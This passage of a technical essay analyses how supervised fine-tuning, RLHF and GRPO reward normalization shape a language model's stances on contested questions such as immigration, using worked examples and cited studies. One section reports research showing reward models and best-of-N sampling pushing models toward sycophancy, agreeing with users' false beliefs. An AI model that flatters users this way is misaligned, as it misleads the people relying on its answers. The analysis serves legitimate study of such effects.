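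The model's stance after SFT also affects its stance after RLHF. Suppose that after SFT the model argues for more immigration 95% of the time, and that 60% of raters prefer the opposing answer. At the optimum with β = 1, the model argues for more immigration 93% of the time. Even if 90% of raters preferred the opposing answer, the figure would be 68%. With β = 0.1 and the 60/40 split, it drops to 25%. So a strong penalty can preserve a stance from SFT even when raters agree that they dislike it, and a stance's survival through RLHF isn't by itself evidence that raters disagreed about it.

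### When answers differ in more than stance

Two answers with fixed scores make the calculation easy, but sampled answers also differ in length, tone and accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a more general formula. Take any yes-or-no feature of a response, such as whether it argues for more immigration, and let q be the share of the starting model's responses that have it. When the KL penalty is strong, the optimum changes that share by approximately

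(1/β) · q(1 − q) · (average reward with the feature − average reward without it).

(The paper writes the KL coefficient as 1/β, as Halpern and colleagues do.) This has the same form as the two-answer gradient, with the difference in average reward replacing the margin.

High reward variance therefore doesn't guarantee pressure on a stance. If the reward model scores long answers much higher, and answers on both sides of the immigration debate are equally long on average, the variance is large but the average gap between stances is zero. Training will make the answers longer and leave the balance of stances about the same. When the variance is low, the average gap between two common stances must be small, because all the answers score nearly the same.

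With a weak penalty, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the averages. Suppose every answer in favor of more immigration scores 0. Of the answers against it, 95% score −0.2, and the other 5% are unusually well written and score 2. The favorable answers score 0.09 higher on average. If the model starts out giving each side equally often, the optimum under a strong penalty (β = 10) is to give favorable answers 50.2% of the time. Under a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the optimal model almost always gives one of the well-written answers against more immigration, so its stance reverses because the best prose happened to be on that side.

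### A test of the direction of change

The same paper tests whether reward gaps predict behavior by studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. The researchers took factual questions from sources such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average.

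Shapira and colleagues then sorted the prompts by the sign of that gap. They sampled N new responses to each prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling). As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and less sycophantic where it was higher for correction. The gaps had been measured on a different model's responses, so this result is more than a repeat of the same measurement. It supports the idea that a reward gap can predict the direction in which behavior will move.

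Best-of-N doesn't test whether small gaps have small effects, because it uses only the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 wouldn't change which responses it selects. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however little it separates the answers, whereas RLHF training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow. Testing the third premise would require sorting prompts by the size of the gap and then training a model on them.

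Shapira and colleagues compare a model trained with PPO to its SFT version, but only on the full set of prompts. The PPO model was more sycophantic overall, which is a little surprising because the reward favored correction on most prompts. The reward gaps may have been larger where the reward favored agreement, or the SFT model may have been less consistent there, which would make q(1 − q) larger. The model could also have learned to agree on some prompts and generalized that to others.

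These questions have correct answers, so they aren't contested prompts. But sycophancy could complicate measurements on contested topics. A reward model can score answers higher for agreeing with the user, whether the user wants more immigration or less. Training would then change many individual answers without changing the language model's average stance on immigration.

### Pressure from other prompts

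So far, each prompt has had its own log odds, but in a real model all prompts share the same parameters. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, describe the consequence for tasks with checkable answers. Let p(x) be the model's chance of success on prompt x. A small training step of size η that improves p(x) changes the chance of success on another prompt x′ by about

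η · ⟨∇p(x), ∇p(x′)⟩,

where the brackets denote the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, success rises on both prompts. If they point in opposing directions, improving one makes the other worse.

Replacing "success" with "argues for more immigration" shows how training on a code prompt affects the model's stance. Suppose the votes on an immigration prompt give it a pressure of 0.10, and the same batch contains 100 consensus prompts with a pressure of 0.55 each. If 1% of each consensus prompt's pressure carries over to the immigration stance, always in the same direction, the total is 0.55, more than five times the immigration prompt's own pressure. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel and typically leave about 0.05.

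Spillover is therefore a bigger concern for habits that raters reward on many topics, such as hedging or agreeing with the user, than for unrelated skills. These numbers are only illustrative. Barakat and colleagues, who studied mathematics and code rather than stances, found that giving extra weight to prompts the model rarely solves can lower its overall success on a single attempt.

The same reward gap can also produce updates of different sizes on different kinds of prompts. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen and Llama models on several tasks at once, sampling each task equally often. The squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for harder mathematics, so the gradient itself was up to about 5.7 times as large. That is slightly more than the difference in pressure between a 90/10 prompt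 and a 60/40 prompt.

Within a single task, responses with larger advantages, meaning rewards further from the average for their prompt, generally had larger gradients. Across tasks, that relationship disappeared, and neither average reward nor the lengths of prompts and responses explained the differences in gradient size. Tasks with larger gradients also didn't reliably improve more. Comparing reward gaps on immigration and code prompts could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which changes the model more. Comparing political prompts with each other should be safer, though the study included no political tasks.

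### Tracking stances through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured when models acquire their stances. They trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and saved copies during training. They then tested the copies on 550 questions adapted from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

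Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers, and agreement was 92%.

SFT changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the training data. Some models trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and others on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. In a sample of examples related to the test questions, about 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The models had largely picked up the stances in their training data, even though people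 mostly use both datasets to teach instruction following.

The researchers then applied three kinds of preference training. PPO uses a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without one. SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, also does without a copy of the starting model to compare against. After training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, the probabilities had changed by these amounts:

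| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: neutral | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That description fits PPO on abortion but understates the results for climate change, where PPO and SimPO raised support by more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration. Neutrality also fell in all nine cases, which looks more like a general shift toward more direct answers than the result of separate votes on each topic.

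Small changes here aren't evidence that divided votes canceled out, because the preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF usually took similar stances and differed mostly in style. UltraFeedback's preferences also come from AI feedback, so human raters had no chance to disagree. HH-RLHF uses human preferences, and stances on abortion stayed fairly stable after training on it too, but its raters were rarely choosing between stances.

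### Training on opposed answers

To find out whether preference training can change stances at all, the researchers built a dataset of clearly contrasting responses. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it. The supportive response was always the preferred one in one version of the dataset, and the opposing response was always preferred in the other.

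On immigration, DPO strongly increased the smaller Llama model's support when supportive responses won, with a reported drift of 0.53. When opposing responses won, it moved the model only part of the way toward them. SimPO raised support by 0.15 when supportive responses won. PPO hardly changed support, with shifts of 0.00 when supportive responses won and −0.02 when opposing ones did.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and they found larger drifts when they reduced β. (They describe β as working the other way in DPO, with smaller values keeping the model closer to its starting point. In the usual reading of DPO's objective, smaller values allow more movement.)

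The penalty probably explains part of the result, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. If the reward model had learned a margin of 2.94, as for a 95% vote, and the SFT model was evenly divided, β would have to be about 37 to limit the final change to 0.02. PPO had also raised support on immigration by 0.11 with ordinary preference data, where the contrast between stances was much weaker. The settings may have differed between the two experiments, but a penalty strong enough to limit the change to 0.02 should also have limited the 0.11 increase.

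The answers the model samples may be part of the explanation. DPO trains directly on the opposed pairs, so it can make an answer more likely even if the model would almost never have written it. PPO scores only what the model produces. If the model gives mostly neutral answers on immigration after SFT, few of its samples clearly take either side. The factor q(1 − q) is then small, and a large margin between the two written answers has little effect. Counting the stances among PPO's samples and comparing their average rewards would show whether this happened.

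Neither experiment isolates rater disagreement. The ordinary datasets had little contrast between stances, and the synthetic one had no disagreement, because the same side always won. For a better test, researchers could randomly relabel the synthetic pairs so that the supportive answer wins 50%, 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and train a separate reward model and language model on each version. They would need a starting model that gives both kinds of answers and a penalty weak enough for one-sided labels to change the model.

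If the third premise is right, early changes in stance should be roughly proportional to the margins of 0, 0.41, 1.10 and 2.20. If training continued with a small β, every version except the 50% one should become strongly supportive.

### Why supervised fine-tuning can set a stance

SFT doesn't depend on reward gaps. When the example answer is A, SFT minimizes −ln q, so the pressure on the log odds of A is 1 − q. If the model gives A only 1% of the time (q = 0.01), that pressure is 0.99. At the same q, a 60/40 preference for A produces an RLHF pressure of 0.004, about 250 times smaller. Developers can use different learning rates in the two stages, so these figures don't predict how much each stage will change a model. But the difference shows why SFT can introduce a rare stance more easily than RLHF can.

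The pressure from SFT also doesn't depend on how many people would have preferred the example. If one person writes an answer in favor of more immigration, SFT makes that stance more likely, even if half the population would have rejected it. Because an even split among raters can weaken RLHF but not SFT, the people or models that write the examples may have much more influence over contested stances than the raters do.

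RLHF may still have helped shape those stances. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat is so neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, a model known for neutral, refusal-like replies. If GPT-3.5 learned to answer that way through RLHF, then SFT on WildChat copied an effect of that earlier RLHF into a new model. In an experiment that starts with WildChat, the resulting neutrality would look like an effect of SFT.

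Evidence from much larger models also suggests that SFT is important. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only SFT after pretraining with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that looked harmful, and a programming task on which the model could cheat. The researchers also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly across the tests.

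The team had expected a different result, and they caution that the finding may not apply to other model families or to later versions of Gemini. The tests didn't measure political stances, and many of them concern behavior on which developers and raters probably agree, such as refusing dangerous requests. If RLHF mainly changed behavior where people agree, we might have expected a large difference on those tests. The lack of one suggests that later training can change little after SFT even on consensus prompts, perhaps because the SFT model already behaves as the reward would encourage it to behave.

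Tracing a trait to SFT doesn't identify which examples caused it. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing examples with an unwanted property often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the trained model. One of the traits it examined was expressing negative emotion. If political stances behave the same way, a developer could delete every SFT example about immigration and the model could still take the same stance on it.

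## What dividing by each prompt's reward spread does

The calculations so far use unscaled reward gaps. Many developers now rescale the gaps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics. GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. If only an answer's stance affected its score, this division would give contested and consensus prompts the same training pressure, and the argument's fourth premise would fail.

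### From unequal gaps to equal pushes

GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, often eight, and scores each of them. It then gives response i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where R_i is the response's reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean is uncontroversial, because it only sets the point of comparison. (PPO trains a second network to estimate that point, and GRPO saves the expense by using the group itself.) The division is what changes the relative weight of different prompts.

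Suppose that on the prompt where raters split 60/40, four of the eight sampled responses give the favored answer and four give the other. The favored answers score 0.41 and the others 0, so the mean is about 0.2. Every response is about 0.2 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also about 0.2, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1. On the 90/10 prompt, the responses are 1.1 from their mean and the standard deviation is 1.1, so the advantages are again +1 and −1.

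In general, dividing the earlier pressure, q(1 − q) · m, by the standard deviation of the rewards, m · √(q(1 − q)), cancels the margin m and leaves

√(q(1 − q)),

which is 0.5 when the model gives both answers equally often. The division raises the pressure on the 60/40 prompt from 0.10 to 0.5 and slightly lowers it on the 90/10 prompt, from 0.55 to 0.5. The 52/48 prompt also gets 0.5, about 25 times as much as before. An exact tie still produces no push, but a preference of 50.1% produces a full one. The favored answer now goes from 50% to 90% in the same number of steps on all of these prompts.

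The division can also change where training ends. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term and doesn't divide it by the spread. With groups of eight, β = 1 and a model that starts by giving each answer half the time, the reward and the penalty balance when the model gives the favored answer about 91% of the time, whether raters split 52/48, 60/40 or 90/10. Without the division, the model would end close to the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the division moves the endpoint on the 52/48 prompt from about 69% to nearly 100%.

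Dividing by a prompt's reward spread doesn't make the sampled answers more varied. If the model gives one answer 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain only that answer. With exact scores, all eight rewards are then equal and the group has no effect. So a stance that the model almost never takes after SFT remains hard to reinforce, however the algorithm scales the rewards.

### What happens when scores contain errors

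Real scores also vary for reasons unrelated to stance. Suppose each response's score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, which adds 0.09 to the variance on every prompt. If the responses are split evenly between the two stances, the true difference between the stances adds 0.04 on the 60/40 prompt and 1.21 on the 90/10 prompt. This difference makes up about 31% of the total variance on the 60/40 prompt, 93% on the 90/10 prompt, and less than 2% on the 52/48 prompt.

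GRPO divides by the total spread of a prompt's rewards, so every prompt ends up with the same amount of variation in its advantages, whatever caused the spread. The pull toward the favored answer becomes 0.28 on the 60/40 prompt and 0.48 on the 90/10 prompt. Some of the unevenness between prompts therefore returns, but the ratio is 1.7 instead of 5.4. The rest of the update on the 60/40 prompt reinforces answers whose rewards happened to be raised by errors.

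When each group has two answers, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. If the model is evenly divided on immigration, half the pairs will contain two answers with the same stance. Their scores differ only because of error, yet one answer still gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1.

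Random errors tend to cancel over many prompts, but rewards for incidental features such as length or format may not, because a reward model may favor those features everywhere. Suppose it adds 0.3 points for each standard deviation of extra length, and length is unrelated to stance. Dividing by the reward spread changes that bonus from 0.3 on both prompts to 0.83 on the 60/40 prompt and 0.26 on the 90/10 prompt. Contested prompts would then push the model being trained toward longer answers about three times as strongly as consensus prompts, and the habit could spread to other prompts.

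Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a general version of the result for random errors. Their study concerns language models trained as agents on tasks such as puzzles and web shopping. For K sampled responses to one prompt, the expected squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate is at least

(1/K) · (σ²/V) · E‖s‖²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, V is the total reward variance on the prompt, and s is the gradient of a response's log probability. In the example, σ²/V is 0.69 on the 60/40 prompt and 0.07 on the 90/10 prompt, so the minimum error is about ten times as large on the contested one if s is similar on both. Without the division, the corresponding limit contains σ² instead of σ²/V and is the same for both prompts.

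The theorem covers only noise that would change if someone scored the same response twice. A rater may vote differently the second time, but a reward model normally gives identical text the same score, so σ² is zero and the bound is uninformative. We can still treat a reward model's errors as random if they vary unpredictably between wordings, but that is an additional assumption.

### Training with and without the division

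The most relevant experiment is in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2025), which introduced DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being both good and different from one another. The team left out the division by the standard deviation and ran ablations, which are comparisons that change one component, to see whether the omission mattered.

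For open-ended tasks, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 WildChat prompts. A learned reward model scored eight responses to each. For mathematics, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an automatic checker that gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These are the results for ordinary GRPO, before they added any reward for diversity:

| Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
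| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| ArenaHard 2.0, win rate in creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| NoveltyBench, number of distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Competition math, solved in one attempt | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Competition math, solved within 128 attempts | 53.4% | 53.4% |

Removing the division improved quality and diversity when a learned model supplied the reward, but had almost no effect in mathematics. Li and colleagues explain this with the same noise argument. A learned model gives slightly different scores to nearly equivalent responses, and dividing by the spread magnifies these differences. Checking whether a math answer is right or wrong doesn't introduce this noise.

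The pattern fits that explanation, but the experiment didn't measure the noise. GPT-4o judged the first two benchmarks, and the error ranges for creative writing overlap slightly. The gain in diversity was also small compared with the loss from training, since the original model gave 5.28 distinct answers. The division affected diversity much more when the reward included DARLING's diversity score. Removing the division then raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49, although the creative-writing win rate fell by 0.9 points, well within the error range.

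Other researchers have also seen small reward differences dominate training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that get a small supplementary reward on top of the reward for completing a task. When every attempt in a group fails, only the supplementary reward varies, and normalization enlarges its tiny differences to full-sized advantages. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes this work alongside Pref-GRPO, an image-generation study that called such enlarged score gaps "illusory advantages". *The Filter Metric* adds that removing the division, or dropping the groups in which every attempt failed, can prevent the resulting collapse.

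Dividing by the reward spread can also bias training when outcomes are random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the prediction matches the true probability. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO pushed predictions to the maximum of 99% for every category whose true rate was above one half, and to the minimum of 1% for those below. The average calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division.

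The result held for a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 when they divided by the group's reward spread and 0.04 when they didn't. PPO, which doesn't use this division, also produced well-calibrated predictions.

For example, suppose an outcome happens 70% of the time and the model's guesses cluster around 70%. A guess one percentage point higher scores about 0.014 better when the outcome happens and about 0.033 worse when it doesn't. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the gain and the loss cancel, so the guesses stay where they are. But GRPO compares guesses within a group, and every guess in a group is scored against the same outcome. Dividing by the group's reward spread makes the upward push when the outcome happens as large as the downward push when it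 doesn't. The upward pushes are more frequent, so the guesses climb toward 99%.

Dividing by the spread would have a similar effect if one person scored every answer in a group. It would discard how much that person cares, as a forced choice does. In the Pell Grant example, the average benefit favors showing the information, although 80% of users would rather not see it. If GRPO scored each group by one random user's benefit, the division would give every user's group the same spread, so the 80% would outweigh the 20% who gain far more.

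These studies show that normalization can magnify small or noisy differences, and that removing it can help when a learned model supplies the reward. None of them sorted prompts by how evenly raters split, so the claim that normalization strengthens training on contested prompts in particular is an inference from the formula. The inference also assumes that contested prompts have small reward gaps, but they often did not under the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested in *Diverging Preferences*. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found that normalization made little difference on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions about which people disagree, though it used rewards that depend on the whole group of answers.

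### The case for dividing

Developers adopted the division because it often makes training faster and more stable. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, offer an explanation based on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Long training steps are safe where curvature is low but overshoot where it is high. Ge and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a prompt's reward variance limits its curvature. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore produces longer steps on low-variance prompts, where they are safer.

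They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in three ways: dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation, dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch of prompts, and not dividing at all. The three did equally well for the first 100 steps or so. By step 300, per-prompt division led no division by about 3 percentage points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones. The lead then narrowed but didn't disappear.

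A 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar ordering in a single run on harder problems. When the model could already solve most of its training problems, the three treatments were statistically indistinguishable. Ge and colleagues expected this, because few prompts still had mixed results and those were similar to one another. This may also be why Li and colleagues saw no effect in mathematics, although the two teams used different models and problems.

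The link between variance and curvature partly carries over to learned rewards. With two answers, both the curvature and the standard deviation are proportional to the reward margin, so training can take a longer step on a prompt with a small margin. But the proofs assume exact gradients. When gradients are noisy, a longer step also magnifies their errors, which are the main worry on contested prompts. Ge and colleagues leave RLHF to future work.

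In math, taking a longer step on hard problems serves the objective, because solving a hard problem earns the same reward as solving an easy one. But under the reward model, switching to the more popular answer raises the reward over five times as much on the 90/10 prompt as on the 60/40 prompt, so the same reason doesn't apply to a longer step on the 60/40 prompt.

A developer might argue that the size of a reward gap isn't worth preserving if it is a poor measure of how strongly raters agreed. Discarding it would then lose less than the theory suggests. But this is a weak reason to divide when errors are large, because the sign of a small gap is then unreliable too.

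### Split answers and split raters

In mathematics and coding, an automatic checker marks each sampled answer right or wrong, and a prompt is contested if the model gets it right about half the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, uses the word in this sense when it explains that the division gives more weight to groups that split 7–1 than to "genuinely contested" ones. Discussions of GRPO often make this point, and it seems to contradict the account above, but it concerns splits among the model's answers, not among raters.

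With right-or-wrong rewards, an even split produces the largest standard deviation, 0.5. A group with seven right answers and one wrong one has a standard deviation of 0.33. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the advantages and dividing by 0.33 triples them, so GRPO amplifies the evenly split group's advantages less. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") that removes the division for this kind of reason. Later papers call the effect a difficulty bias because it favors very easy and very hard prompts.

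The evenly split (4–4) group still gets the biggest update after the division. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of GRPO's update is the rewards' standard deviation times a term that contrasts the right answers with the wrong ones. Without the division, the update is proportional to the variance. If the contrast is the same for both groups, the 4–4 group's update is 2.3 times as large as the 7–1 group's without the division and 1.5 times as large with it. For a collection of about 216,000 math problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that extremely easy or hard problems supply 14% of the training signal without the division and 25% with it.

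When raters split evenly and a reward model has averaged their votes into a score, the spread is close to its minimum, so dividing by it gives these prompts the largest boost. In a third arrangement, a developer skips the reward model and sends each sampled answer to one random rater, who gives it 1 if they prefer it to the opposing answer and 0 if they don't. With raters split 50/50, the rewards vary as much as coin flips but contain no information about which answer to favor.

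| Source of the reward | What splits evenly | Reward spread | Useful signal | Boost from dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check, right or wrong | The model's answers | Largest | Strong | Smallest |
| Reward model fitted to many votes | The raters | Near zero, apart from errors | Almost none | Largest |
| One random rater's vote per answer | The raters | Largest | None | Smallest |

Using single votes as rewards would preserve the unevenness that the argument predicts. If the model gives both answers equally often, the variance of the votes is 0.25 on both the 60/40 and 90/10 prompts. The true difference between the answers accounts for 4% of that variance on the 60/40 prompt and 64% on the 90/10 prompt. In a large group, dividing by the spread doubles the pressure on both prompts, from 0.05 to 0.1 on the first and from 0.2 to 0.4 on the second, so the pressure on the 90/10 prompt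 is still four times as large. Normalization therefore cancels the effect of disagreement only if a reward model has already turned that disagreement into a small reward gap.

### Other ways to scale or select prompts

Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread, so the pressures are calculated from the raw gaps. It also handles response length differently, because GRPO's method can lead to longer and longer wrong answers. Batch-wide scaling divides every prompt's rewards by the same number, which makes training less sensitive to the overall reward scale but preserves the differences between prompts.

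Another option is to discard the prompts with the least reward variance. Wang, Gui and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by variance and keep those at the top that together account for, say, 90% of the total variance. The table below shows the results of these methods on a batch that is half 60/40 prompts and half 90/10 prompts, with evenly divided answers and the same score errors as before. The last two columns give the standard deviation of those errors after scaling.

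| Method | Pull toward favored answer, 60/40 | Pull toward favored answer, 90/10 | Errors, 60/40 | Errors, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only (Dr. GRPO) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Divide by each prompt's spread (GRPO) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Divide by the batch's spread | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Subtract the mean and filter by variance | 0 | 0.55 | – | 0.30 |

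Batch-wide scaling gives almost the same balance between the prompts as no division, but its effect depends on what else is in the batch. If every prompt were contested, the batch's spread would be as small as each prompt's own, and the algorithm would enlarge the gaps and the errors just as GRPO does. So a developer who trains on political questions in a separate stage could get much stronger effects from the same votes than one who mixes those questions with coding tasks.

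Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, come closest to studying disagreement between people. They argue that GRPO's normalization favors dominant preferences, and they instead normalize each reward using the past rewards of users with similar preferences. In effect, this multiplies GRPO's advantage by the ratio of the group's spread to the typical spread for those users, and adds a correction for the difference between the group's average and theirs. A prompt with unusually small reward gaps therefore gets a small push again.

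When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to pick which of four movies a user would watch next, it was right 65.8% of the time with this method and 63.8% with GRPO. Ten clusters of users also gave better training results than a single cluster, which puts everyone on one scale. These results suggest that the choice of comparison group matters. But the model was given the user's profile and history, and the reward was based on the user's actual next movie, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people with opposing views have to share one answer.

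Filtering would have the most drastic effect on contested prompts. In the example batch, the 90/10 prompts alone account for about 91% of the total variance, so a 90% threshold removes every 60/40 prompt. The model's stance on those questions could then change only through training on other prompts. A developer might want that to keep narrow majorities of raters from deciding political questions, but filtering would also remove prompts on which a 60% preference reflects a real difference in quality.

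For agent tasks, the filter usually helped. With PPO, it raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%. The researchers also ranked the prompts by variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. The model trained on the highest-variance quarter reached 21% success, compared with 11% for the lowest. With GRPO, filtering raised the average over four tasks by 3.7 percentage points but lowered success by 3 points on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses slippery ice. In a similar setting where filtering also hurt, all the prompts had roughly equal variance, so the filter discarded useful data.

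The popular algorithm DAPO filters less aggressively, discarding only groups whose rewards are all identical, as when every answer to a math problem is wrong. A reward model almost never gives eight different responses exactly the same score, so contested prompts would pass this filter even if the differences in score were pure error.

Variance is also a poor guide when the rewards are random. In FrozenLake, the filter's advantage disappeared once chance determined 80% or more of the agent's movements, because prompts could then have high variance even when the model had nothing to learn from them. The same would happen if each reward were a single rater's vote. Once the model had mostly learned the right answer to a consensus prompt, votes on it would vary less than votes on a prompt that divided raters evenly, so the filter would keep the contested prompt and discard the consensus one.

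## What a model should be rewarded for when raters disagree

Dropping every 60/40 prompt would keep a narrow majority from changing the model's stance, and a nearly flat reward has a weaker version of the same effect. Whether that is a fault depends on what the model should do when people want different answers. At least five aims are defensible. Suppose 52% of people prefer an answer that argues for raising immigration, 48% prefer one that argues for cutting it, and training fully achieves its aim:

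| Aim | What earns reward | The model's answer on immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the stance alone | Nothing that depends on stance | Whatever it was before RLHF |
| Follow the majority | Agreeing with the majority | Almost always for raising it |
| Seek wide acceptance | Being acceptable to many people | Probably both cases, side by side |
| Match the spread of opinion | A mix of answers like the population's | For raising it 52% of the time |
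| Maximize average benefit | The average gain to people | Depends on how much each side cares |

Weak training pressure on contested prompts suits the first aim. Under the other four, it can leave the model's behavior far from what it should be, but training harder on the same pooled reward would mostly serve the second aim.

### Leaving the stance alone

The best argument for not training a model toward either stance is that the raters have no authority to decide which one it should take. About 40 contractors labeled InstructGPT's training data, and nobody chose them to decide what millions of users would read about immigration. If raters split almost evenly, a developer can reasonably decline to train on the slight majority's preference. The reward would then score every stance equally but still favor accurate, clear answers.

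But the model then keeps a stance that nobody voted on. That stance comes from pretraining and SFT, and in experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, the choice between two ordinary instruction datasets was enough to make a model mostly neutral or mostly supportive on immigration. Users may not like the result. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted. Perceived slant is only one measure of bias, but a stance is hard to defend as untouched when it came from somebody's choice of training data and a sentence or two in the prompt can shift it.

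### Following the majority

Majority rule is the usual way to settle persistent disagreements. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that many people think it gives even the losing side a reason to comply, particularly when people vote on many issues and those who lose on one can win on another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should give whatever answer a majority ranks first, and that adding an irrelevant third option shouldn't change this.

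A developer with this aim would train on majority labels from large panels. The 60/40 prompt should then get as much training pressure as the 95/5 one, and giving it less would be a flaw.

The main objection is that the losing side gets nothing, and the same people may lose every time. If opinions on immigration, policing and religion are correlated, the same 48% could be in the minority on all three. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% favored keeping privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% favored equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. A model that followed the larger side nationally would contradict most people in one of these groups, whichever side that was.

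Majority opinion can also change. In Gallup's figures, far more respondents wanted to cut immigration than raise it in 2024, but slightly more wanted to raise it than cut it in 2026. A model trained on majority labels in 2024 would have produced firm arguments for what was the minority view by 2026.

### Rewarding what most people accept

Some answers are nobody's favorite but acceptable to nearly everyone. Halpern and colleagues give an example where one response is worth 2 to every rater, while another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. Someone who cares about fairness might prefer the first, and one way to express this preference is Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. For two people, one from each half, that gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second.

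Pooled votes can't identify the first response, because half the raters prefer each. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater is never enough for this, even in fairly simple models of how people choose. Two comparisons per rater are enough under mild conditions, because they show which preferences the same person holds.

A developer could also ask people directly whether each answer is acceptable and reward it by the share who say yes. Chua and colleagues collected this kind of data in Malaysia. They recruited 20 people from several ethnic groups and age bands, and wrote prompts based on topics that recurred on Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts. Three language models answered every prompt. Three participants then marked each answer as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept.

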